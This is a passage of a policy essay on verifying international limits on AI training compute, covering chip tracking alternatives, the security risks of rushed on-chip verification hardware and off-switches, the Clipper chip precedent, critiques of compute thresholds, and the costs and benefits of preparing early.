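An agreement would also discourage people from joining such projects. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. He expects a ban to cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative. Many researchers would not want to risk prison, and investors would leave the field.

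### How many chips does research need?

The remaining researchers might not need many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers the hardware speed and total operations used in each one's experiments. By these estimates, eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. About half also needed no more operations than training GPT-2, a 2019 model.

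The researchers who invented the transformer, for example, trained each model on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. But some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

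Barnett probably understates how much compute the researchers used, since he counted only the experiments they published. He left out failed attempts, closed companies' inventions, and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so some innovations may have needed less compute than the papers report.

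The requirements have also been rising. Among the innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year across the dataset. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. That is over a hundred times as many as eight, but a site with that many would draw only about 1 megawatt and could still be mistaken for a hospital or a hotel.

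A ban on research is therefore harder to verify from buildings and power use than a ban on large training runs. Reviewing code on monitored clusters also helps less if a secret laboratory has enough chips of its own to train a dangerous model.

### What could take over from chip tracking?

Evidence from buildings and power use could replace much of chip tracking for the loosest of the proposed bans. A run of $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days needs about 290,000 H100s, which draw roughly 290 megawatts. Even a determined government would struggle to hide a single site that large, but it could use low-communication training to divide the work among 29 sites of 10,000 H100s each, and each site would be near the limit of detection.

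They are much less useful for stricter bans. A run of $10^{25}$ operations needs about 3 megawatts, slightly less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed. A run of $10^{24}$, the limit in the draft treaty, needs only 0.3 megawatts.

At those sizes, whistleblowing and intelligence work are the best substitutes for chip records. Both could begin quickly and don't depend on who makes the chips, but they become less effective as secret projects get smaller. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research, because a project will then need compute but no experts. Tests of models and reviews of code can supplement this evidence, but only for organisations that have something to show inspectors.

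Tracking new chips from the factory is more reliable than any of the substitutes, because inspectors follow each chip and don't have to recognise the building it ends up in. The lower an agreement's limit, the more it would lose if governments stopped keeping the tracking records.

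## What are the risks of rushing verification hardware?

A flawed verification feature can be worse for an agreement than no feature at all. One party may cheat by defeating it while the others still rely on it, and criminals may exploit it to attack ordinary data centres. Unlike a poor inspector, whom governments can withdraw, a flawed circuit stays in the chip for as long as the chip works.

### What haste leaves out

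Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chipmakers typically compromise on security testing because they rush to release products before their competitors. Most buyers can't tell how secure a chip is, so chipmakers face little market penalty for this.

Even ordinary errors take a long time to find. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026) describes how engineers checked the design of a chip for a particle detector at CERN. The simulations took about 200 days with 64 running at once, and the engineers concluded that shortcuts risk missing errors that would require a costly late redesign. The 180 days in the original draft of the Chip Security Act would be enough for new firmware but not for new circuits.

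Fixing a flaw after the design has gone to the factory can take up to two more months and cost $5–7 million or more, according to *Chat Debugging* (2026). That is a small sum for Nvidia, but the fix only helps chips that the factory hasn't made yet. If somebody finds the flaw three years after launch, millions of chips may already have it.

Even a design without mistakes can become insecure later. Ansari notes that if a chip's circuits support only one encryption method and somebody breaks it, the owner has to replace the hardware. James Petrie's proposed off-switches have this problem, because the keys for checking licences are in permanent memory and quantum computers might one day break the signature method.

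### Who would attack the chips?

How much security is enough depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely attack | What the hardware must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Altering firmware or disguising their work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment they can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
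| States | Laboratory attacks on individual chips, or sabotage in the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

A state with a specialised laboratory can probably defeat the protections on any chip it holds, so waiting for tamper-proof hardware might delay a treaty forever. But the laboratory would have to work on one chip at a time. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a very capable state, and inspectors who examined a random sample could find the damage. He therefore sets the standard at tamper-evident hardware, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its seals, which a country can break but can't easily break in secret.

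This reasoning works best when cheating requires many chips. Violating the strictest proposed ban would take only 290 H100s, which a laboratory might be able to obtain. Aarne and Petrie add that a thief may need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of protected hardware.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. An agent can put a backdoor into a whole production run with a single change to the design or the factory process. Inspectors would find no broken seals, because the chips left the factory with the backdoor already in them.

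To catch this, Aarne and Petrie would test about one finished device in a thousand in detail. That gives a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, but only 25% if there are 290. They would also station observers from rival blocs in the factory, have someone other than the manufacturer test the security processors, and assign devices to customers at random so that a saboteur couldn't arrange to buy the altered ones. Governments would have to organise most of this before production began. If they rushed the chips out first, they could still take samples apart later, but they would have missed the chance to observe production.

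### Weaknesses in commercial secure processors

The quickest way to build verification hardware is to reuse the protected areas that AI chips and server processors already have. Cloud companies use these areas to assure customers that nobody else can read their data.

Researchers have broken these protections on machines they could physically handle. In October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* confirmed one such attack, which exposed data that AMD's technology was supposed to keep secret. AMD doesn't plan a fix because the product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* discusses similar weaknesses in Nvidia's and Intel's technology.

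AMD's position makes sense for a cloud customer, who can usually rely on the cloud company to guard its building. Under a treaty, however, the building's owner is the suspect, and CNAS wanted these features hardened against that kind of attacker. A government that extracted a chip's secret signing key could produce genuine-looking signed reports that lied about where the chip was or what it had computed. Signed reports are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but stronger where cameras and seals would show that somebody had opened the server.

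FlexHEG, the design with a separate guarantee processor, encloses the whole chip to prevent such attacks. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) admit in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Petrie's off-switches may also be hard to protect. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for the defences that bank cards need against similar attacks.

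The danger is greatest if governments don't know how weak the hardware is. Suppose they think there is a probability $c$ that a rival is cheating, and that the hardware catches cheating with probability $d$. After a clean report, the probability of cheating is

$$\frac{c(1-d)}{c(1-d)+(1-c)}$$

If the prior probability of cheating ($c$) is 20% and governments think the hardware catches 90% of cheating ($d$), a clean report lowers their estimate of the probability of cheating to about 2%. If the hardware actually catches only 10%, the probability should be 18%. Governments that believed the 2% figure might withdraw inspectors or, as Ansari fears, stop paying for something better.

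### Off-switches, keys and suspicion

Features that can stop a chip create a different danger. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and lists hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its processors. An attacker who stole the keys for signing licences, or kept new licences from reaching the chips, might shut down many data centres at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out Petrie's design, acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work by accident.

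NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose such controls, and most proposals cover data-centre AI chips, not the processors inside scanners. Designers can also reduce the risk. FlexHEG, for example, separates its tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A feature that only reports what a chip is doing avoids most of the problem because it cannot stop anything.

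Whoever holds the keys to an off-switch has power over every country that depends on the chips. At present that would mostly be the United States, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist. He also warns that authoritarian governments could abuse such controls, and that large AI companies could use them to keep out competitors.

Sharing the keys helps, and FlexHEG would do this for changes to its rules. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of a group of major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

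Shared control has its own weakness, because a state might secretly find a way round the rules on a very large number of chips, then block any change to the rules by withholding its signature. It would then be the only state free to train whatever it liked. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make automatically enforced rules unacceptable to important states. If the chips only reported violations, the other states could abandon the agreement as soon as they detected one.

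Secrecy and haste also increase suspicion. In August 2025, soon after China's regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) suggested that American chips might already contain features for monitoring their use. Aarne and Petrie mention a precedent for such fears, the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A government that caught another country's chips spying on it might later refuse even a good verification device that it had helped to design.

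### What happened to the Clipper chip?

In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting phone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, and the NSA's plans for an alternative were "hurriedly drawn up", as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The result was the Clipper chip, announced in 1993, which encrypted calls with a secret method but also sent an encrypted copy of each call's key that the government could unlock with a warrant. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip and promised to buy many of the phones, which cost over $1,000 each.

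Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a related device that the NSA had given him. In 1994 he showed that users could keep the encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, and the government had abandoned it by the end of the decade.

Critics of compulsory chip features often cite the Clipper chip, sometimes inaccurately. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* states that a flaw in the chip "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The flaw actually let users shut the government out. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes Blaze, who reported the flaw, as writing that his methods didn't let an attacker read anybody's messages. NIST added that the government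 had known users could bypass the feature but accepted the risk because bypassing it took so much trouble. Clipper is therefore a better example of false assurance than of a new security hole.

Clipper is an imperfect comparison for AI chips. It was voluntary for private companies, although strict export rules on other encryption pressured them to adopt it, so its failure doesn't show what would happen to a compulsory feature. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw, partly because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required expensive hardware. Nobody can replace an AI chip with free software, and the security hardware should be a small part of the chip's price. Clipper gave the government access to what people said, whereas a verification feature could report how much computation a company did without revealing its data.

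The Chip Security Act's supporters reject the comparison too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the provision it cites only bars reading the bill as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, criticises the bill for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms, which could harm American chipmakers without making anybody safer.

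Clipper's history is most relevant to how engineers should develop verification hardware. One agency designed the system in secret, and independent researchers could test it only after it was on sale.

### How could governments move quickly without these mistakes?

Verification features could be optional at first. Petrie and colleagues would start with data centres whose operators already want to protect their models from theft, using locks, seals and cameras alongside existing chip security. This would expose flaws while the stakes were still fairly low. Governments could then require the improved version at certain sites, and rival states could review it before relying on it in a treaty. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that retrofitted tamper-evident hardware, backed by occasional inspections, could be widespread in three to eight years, sooner than fully tamper-proof chips.

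Engineers could publish the design from the start and pay outsiders to attack it. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving researchers randomly chosen devices and rewarding intelligence agencies for breaking into the production process. They warn that a published design can still contain a subtle backdoor, so rival countries might have to design it together and justify each choice. If they can't do that, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. That would make a secret backdoor much harder to use, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

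Updatable firmware lets engineers fix many flaws after installation, but anyone who steals the signing keys can install harmful firmware the same way. Parts that can't be updated need the longest testing, and it helps to keep them as simple as possible.

Hardware that stays inactive until governments reach an agreement would give nobody control over the chips in the meantime. But an unexplained dormant feature looks a lot like a backdoor, and an attacker may be able to switch it on. It would be safer if buyers could examine the design and confirm that the feature was off.

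### Is a flawed system better than none?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no governance mechanism is invulnerable, but that hardware can still raise the minimum level of accountability. Whether it does depends largely on what happens to the other checks. Suppose inspectors, network taps and informers together catch 60% of violations, and a flawed chip feature independently catches 30%. Together they catch

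$$1-(1-0.6)(1-0.3)=72\%$$

If governments trust the chips too much and cut the other checks until they catch only 30%, the total detection rate falls to 51%, which is worse than having no chip feature. The feature also helps less if a single stolen key can defeat several checks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and Cankaya and colleagues both propose equipment that works alongside existing chips, so a flaw in the chip's security need not compromise the rest of the verification system.

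Flawed verification hardware is probably better than nothing if it only reports information, engineers can update or remove it, and governments keep the other checks. But a flawed off-switch in every new chip could easily be worse than nothing, because it adds the risk of a mass shutdown and may make rivals less willing to reach an agreement later. Ansari recommends funding research into immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they work.

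Waiting also carries risks, because factories keep making chips with no built-in way for inspectors to check them. But if very capable AI is only a year or two away, new circuits will come too late even if they are rushed, so there is little reason to cut their testing short. Governments may then have to accept firmware that a state could defeat, and use other checks to make up for its weaknesses.

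## Is the window wider than claimed, or was there never one?

Some critics think there is no deadline, because compute was never a workable basis for verification. Others accept that compute-based verification could work, but think governments have longer to build it than the closing-window argument claims.

### Is AI compute just ordinary computing?

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, doubts that AI is a separate thing that can be governed. He regards what people call AI as a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, with no clear line between AI applications and the rest. Governing AI would therefore mean controlling chip production, the internet, cloud companies and software all at once. No single state has the authority to do that, and trying would require an extraordinary centralisation of power. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position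 in the literature and quotes Mueller's description of AI compute as "just distributed computing".

Mueller denies that concentrated chipmaking gives inspectors a control point. If any computer can contribute to training, watching the few firms that make AI chips isn't enough. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that illustrates the difficulty. Training the language model BLOOM took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which a developer could in theory disguise as 58 separate runs of $10^{22}$. If the developer spread those runs over several cloud companies, the companies would notice only by comparing records of their customers' work. Enforcing a rule about large runs would then require monitoring many ordinary ones.

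But AI chips are still a tiny and unusual part of computing. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, puts them at about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute from any controls, so phones and office servers would be unaffected. Even in Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet, participants were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia data-centre chips.

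Software can also distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari describes classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But those results came from cloud data centres with cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer who disguises the work.

The case against Mueller still has a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as compute limits fall, but they considered only specialised AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. If better algorithms make that possible, Mueller's description will be accurate. Today, a run of $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, which inspectors can look for without controlling everybody's laptop. Mueller's objection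 explains well how the window could close, but it doesn't show that the window was never open.

Mueller's research group also doubts that rival states will ever agree to be checked. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes an earlier article by the group, which argues that governments would not trust each other enough to stop or to let foreign inspectors examine their advanced systems. Even if inspectors reliably caught a violation, nobody could force a powerful government to comply. When the group earlier promoted a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, it found that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit rather than working out what to do.

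Verification can be useful even if no one enforces the agreement, because a government that detects cheating can resume its own AI development. That threat may deter cheating, provided inspectors would detect it before the cheater gained a decisive lead. But the group is right that better equipment won't produce an agreement by itself.

### Does compute measure the wrong thing?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues instead that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so inspectors could measure training compute perfectly and still miss the dangerous models.

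Part of her evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Small models also often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a model's size is not the same as its training compute. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is more than training BLOOM took.

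Hooker's other points are harder to answer. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's next-word predictions, but not which practical abilities will appear. So nobody has a scientific reason for choosing a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations over one ten times higher or lower. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any given question, and the rules Hooker examined didn't specify whether to count the training of every part. American rules from 2023 set a lower threshold, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total.

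Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats thresholds as one tool among many, to be used alongside limits based on what models can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they at least identify the right models to examine, since the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

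Hooker wouldn't abandon compute entirely either. She suggests examining the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. A fixed limit can quickly cover far more models than its authors intended. Only a handful of models exceeded the EU's limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024, but Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 to exceed it by the end of 2028.

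Using compute to decide which models to examine works well enough in the EU, where crossing the limit brings extra duties. A treaty that bans every run above a limit is harder to defend. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports a role for compute thresholds in regulation but advises against using them to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

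Negotiators may have nothing better than a compute limit. Hooker's yearly ranking wouldn't help them much, because they would have to know about every model, including secret ones, to rank them. They could set a low limit and accept that it would forbid many harmless runs, but it still wouldn't catch a small specialised model that was dangerous. Hooker's objection therefore shows that compute-based verification can't cover every danger, but it is much weaker against an agreement aimed at general-purpose models that need a lot of compute.

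Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a limit becomes less useful because it gives developers another reason to use less compute. This effect is probably small for a reporting rule, since companies already save a lot of money by training efficiently. It could be larger under a ban, because more efficient training would become one of the few legal ways to build a better model.

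### Could the technology arrive too late?

A critic could accept everything the closing-window argument says about chips and still reject its conclusion. Governments can influence nearly all AI chip production today, but they have no tested feature to demand, and they may lose that influence before they have one. On Ansari's timetable, the mechanisms a treaty most needs would be ready between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest, while concentrated chipmaking would end in 2032 or 2036. He also notes that nobody has fabricated the two leading designs for on-chip metering, FlexHEG and Petrie's off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks.

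Verification may be delayed because governments will pay for it only after a frightening incident. By then, AI may need fewer chips and buyers may have other suppliers. If so, verification hardware would never be ready while chipmaking was still concentrated, and starting now would be pointless.

However, they need to coincide only while manufacturers are adding the feature, not until it has spread everywhere. A circuit that engineers start designing now would probably first ship between late 2029 and late 2030, one to two years before Ansari's earlier closing date. If every new chip then included it and the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips with the circuit would provide between 60% and 84% of that power by the start of 2032.

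This is optimistic. It requires the first design to work and governments to mandate it immediately, and a two-year delay would reduce the share to zero or nearly zero. But it shows that even the pessimistic date doesn't rule out on-chip features.

The objection also doesn't apply to verification that uses inspectors, cameras and power cut-offs, which are available now, while a few companies still make nearly all AI chips.

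### Why might the window be wider?

There are also reasons to think that governments have more time than Ansari's dates suggest.

| Reason | What it denies | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| New fabs are large and visible | That inspectors will lose track of chipmaking as it spreads | When a country refuses to let inspectors in |
| Every new generation of chips is another chance to add features | That missing one deadline is final | For chips already sold |
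| Frontier clusters keep growing | That large training runs are getting harder to find | Under a ban on a fixed level of ability |
| Inspectors can check any company's chips if the host country agrees | That verification depends on a concentrated supply chain | For hidden chips |

Ansari cites fewer than two dozen fabs that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. If that number doubled, inspectors would still have fewer than fifty sites to watch, compared with the hundreds of large data centres that already exist. Satellite images can reveal new fabs during construction, so governments would have some warning.

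However, seeing a fab doesn't give anyone power over its owner. Fifty fabs would be few enough for counting chips if their governments cooperated, but could easily be too many for imposing a new circuit, because any one owner could refuse and sell chips without it to buyers who didn't want it.

Later chip generations offer another chance to add the feature, but each missed generation leaves more chips without it. Those chips matter a great deal under a ban on a fixed level of ability, but much less under an agreement that covers only the largest runs of the day, and the window for such an agreement may never close.

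### How have earlier warnings held up?

People have been warning that time is short since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The Internet Governance Project points out that humanity has survived the three years since. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a catastrophe by now, but those who warned about verification made other predictions.

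In autumn 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that training across scattered computers could make thresholds harder to use. In mid-2025, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* called the next 24 months critical for agreeing on safeguards, before a race between the United States and China came to dominate AI development.

| Date | Source | Warning | Situation in December 2026 |
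|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Shavit | The sooner chipmakers add logging features, the more chips they will cover | Tens of millions of H100-equivalents exist, almost all without such features |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | Compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year | Training a model of a given ability takes far less compute, but the five largest owners hold a bigger share of it |
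| Autumn 2024 | Hyperdimensional | Decentralised training could undermine thresholds | The largest known run over the internet produced a model about three years behind the leading companies |
| June 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | The window might close within a few years | TSMC still does about 90% of advanced chip fabrication |
| Mid-2025 | The Cairo Review | The next 24 months are critical | The two governments have started talks but not agreed to inspections |
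| April 2026 | Ansari | There is "essentially no margin for delay" | The strongest on-chip features are still at the research stage |

Chip production has hardly dispersed since 2023, and chip ownership has become more concentrated. Anyone who took the early warnings to mean that chipmaking would soon spread has been wrong so far. The warnings about training needing less compute and about unmonitored chips have been much more accurate. The best guess for how much the compute needed for training falls each year has risen from threefold to tenfold.

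Progress on verification hardware has been disappointing. Chip companies would have finished developing secure on-chip mechanisms in mid-2025 on the fastest schedule in CNAS's January 2024 estimate. Apart from Nvidia's software checks, they have produced little, and nobody has built a chip that could resist tampering by a government's engineers. The estimated time to finish has barely fallen in the almost three years since CNAS made its estimate.

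This explains why the warnings sound repetitive. "Start now, because this takes six years" was reasonable advice in 2024 and can still be reasonable in 2026 if few people have started, although each year without serious work reduces whatever time there was by a year.

It is too early to tell whether the window will close when Ansari expects. None of the warnings in the table predicted that it would close by 2026, so the fact that it is still open is weak evidence against them. The warnings also don't all refer to the same window. The Cairo Review meant a period for diplomacy, while Ansari meant the period when chip production is concentrated. When a centre at Fudan University described Anthropic's June 2026 call for a pause, it meant a window for intervention that would close if AI improved itself faster than governments could respond.

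### Does a deadline lead to bad decisions?

The Cairo Review's essay also sets a deadline, but it mainly warns about what happens when governments see AI chips as a chokepoint. It argues that American officials combined the idea that controlling hardware could control AI with the idea that the United States should exploit its rivals' dependence on a few suppliers. The resulting export controls, which began in October 2022, cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked progress on international safety rules, according to the essay. It also suggests that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies using Taiwanese chips were about to build AI of decisive strategic importance.

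The essay doesn't calculate the cost, and the US-China talks of 2026 show that the controls haven't prevented all cooperation. But the essay is right that urgency can serve other purposes. In an older example from the Internet Governance Project, the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians. Under time pressure, governments might similarly require chip features before engineers have tested them properly.

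Supporters of early work reply that preparation, such as writing software for location checks, is cheap and easy to reverse, because a government can cancel a pilot project or stop funding a laboratory. But it can't remove a circuit from millions of chips, and a country that has built its own chip industry in response to sanctions won't dismantle it when the sanctions end.

Some preparation can do harm, however. A chip registry is cheap, but Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse one. Deleting the registry later wouldn't undo the harm. The reply is convincing for research, testing and joint experiments, but weaker for anything that gives a government new information about chip owners or power over them.

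### When does preparation pay?

The earlier condition for early work, $pB > C$, used a single figure for the benefit, although the tools might fail or make no difference. Let $a$ be the chance that governments want an agreement in time (the earlier $p$), $w$ the chance that the verification tools work, and $m$ the chance that the agreement would have failed without early preparation. If a working agreement is worth $V$ and preparation costs $C$, it pays when

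$$a \times w \times m \times V > C$$

The numbers below are invented. The two columns differ only in the chance that governments want an agreement.

| | Agreement plausible | Agreement very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Governments want an agreement in time ($a$) | 20% | 0.5% |
| The tools work ($w$) | 50% | 50% |
| Early preparation makes the difference ($m$) | 10% | 10% |
| Preparation proves decisive ($a \times w \times m$) | 1% | 0.025% |
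| Expected benefit if $V$ is $1 trillion | $10 billion | $250 million |
| Is a $500 million research programme worthwhile? | Yes | No |
| Are compulsory circuits costing $50 billion worthwhile? | No | No |

With these figures, the research programme is worth its cost if the chance that governments will want an agreement is above 1%. The compulsory circuits would only break even if an agreement were certain. So someone can consistently support research and testing while opposing a mandate.

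The events of 2026 don't show which column is closer to the truth. Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause* reports that American officials think any slowdown could give China a decisive advantage, but also that Trump discussed cooperation on AI safety in Beijing. Preparation could make an agreement more or less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to sign if reliable checks let permitted work continue. But a device that one country designed alone could make its rival more suspicious.

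The value of an agreement matters just as much. Somebody who thinks it could prevent a global catastrophe might put $V$ at $100 trillion. The research programme would then be worthwhile even in the pessimistic column, with an expected benefit of $25 billion, and compulsory circuits would be worth their cost if the chance of governments wanting an agreement were above 1%. The Internet Governance Project would dispute this value as well as the odds, because it thinks an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. That could make $V$ negative, and a higher chance of agreement would then be a reason not to prepare.
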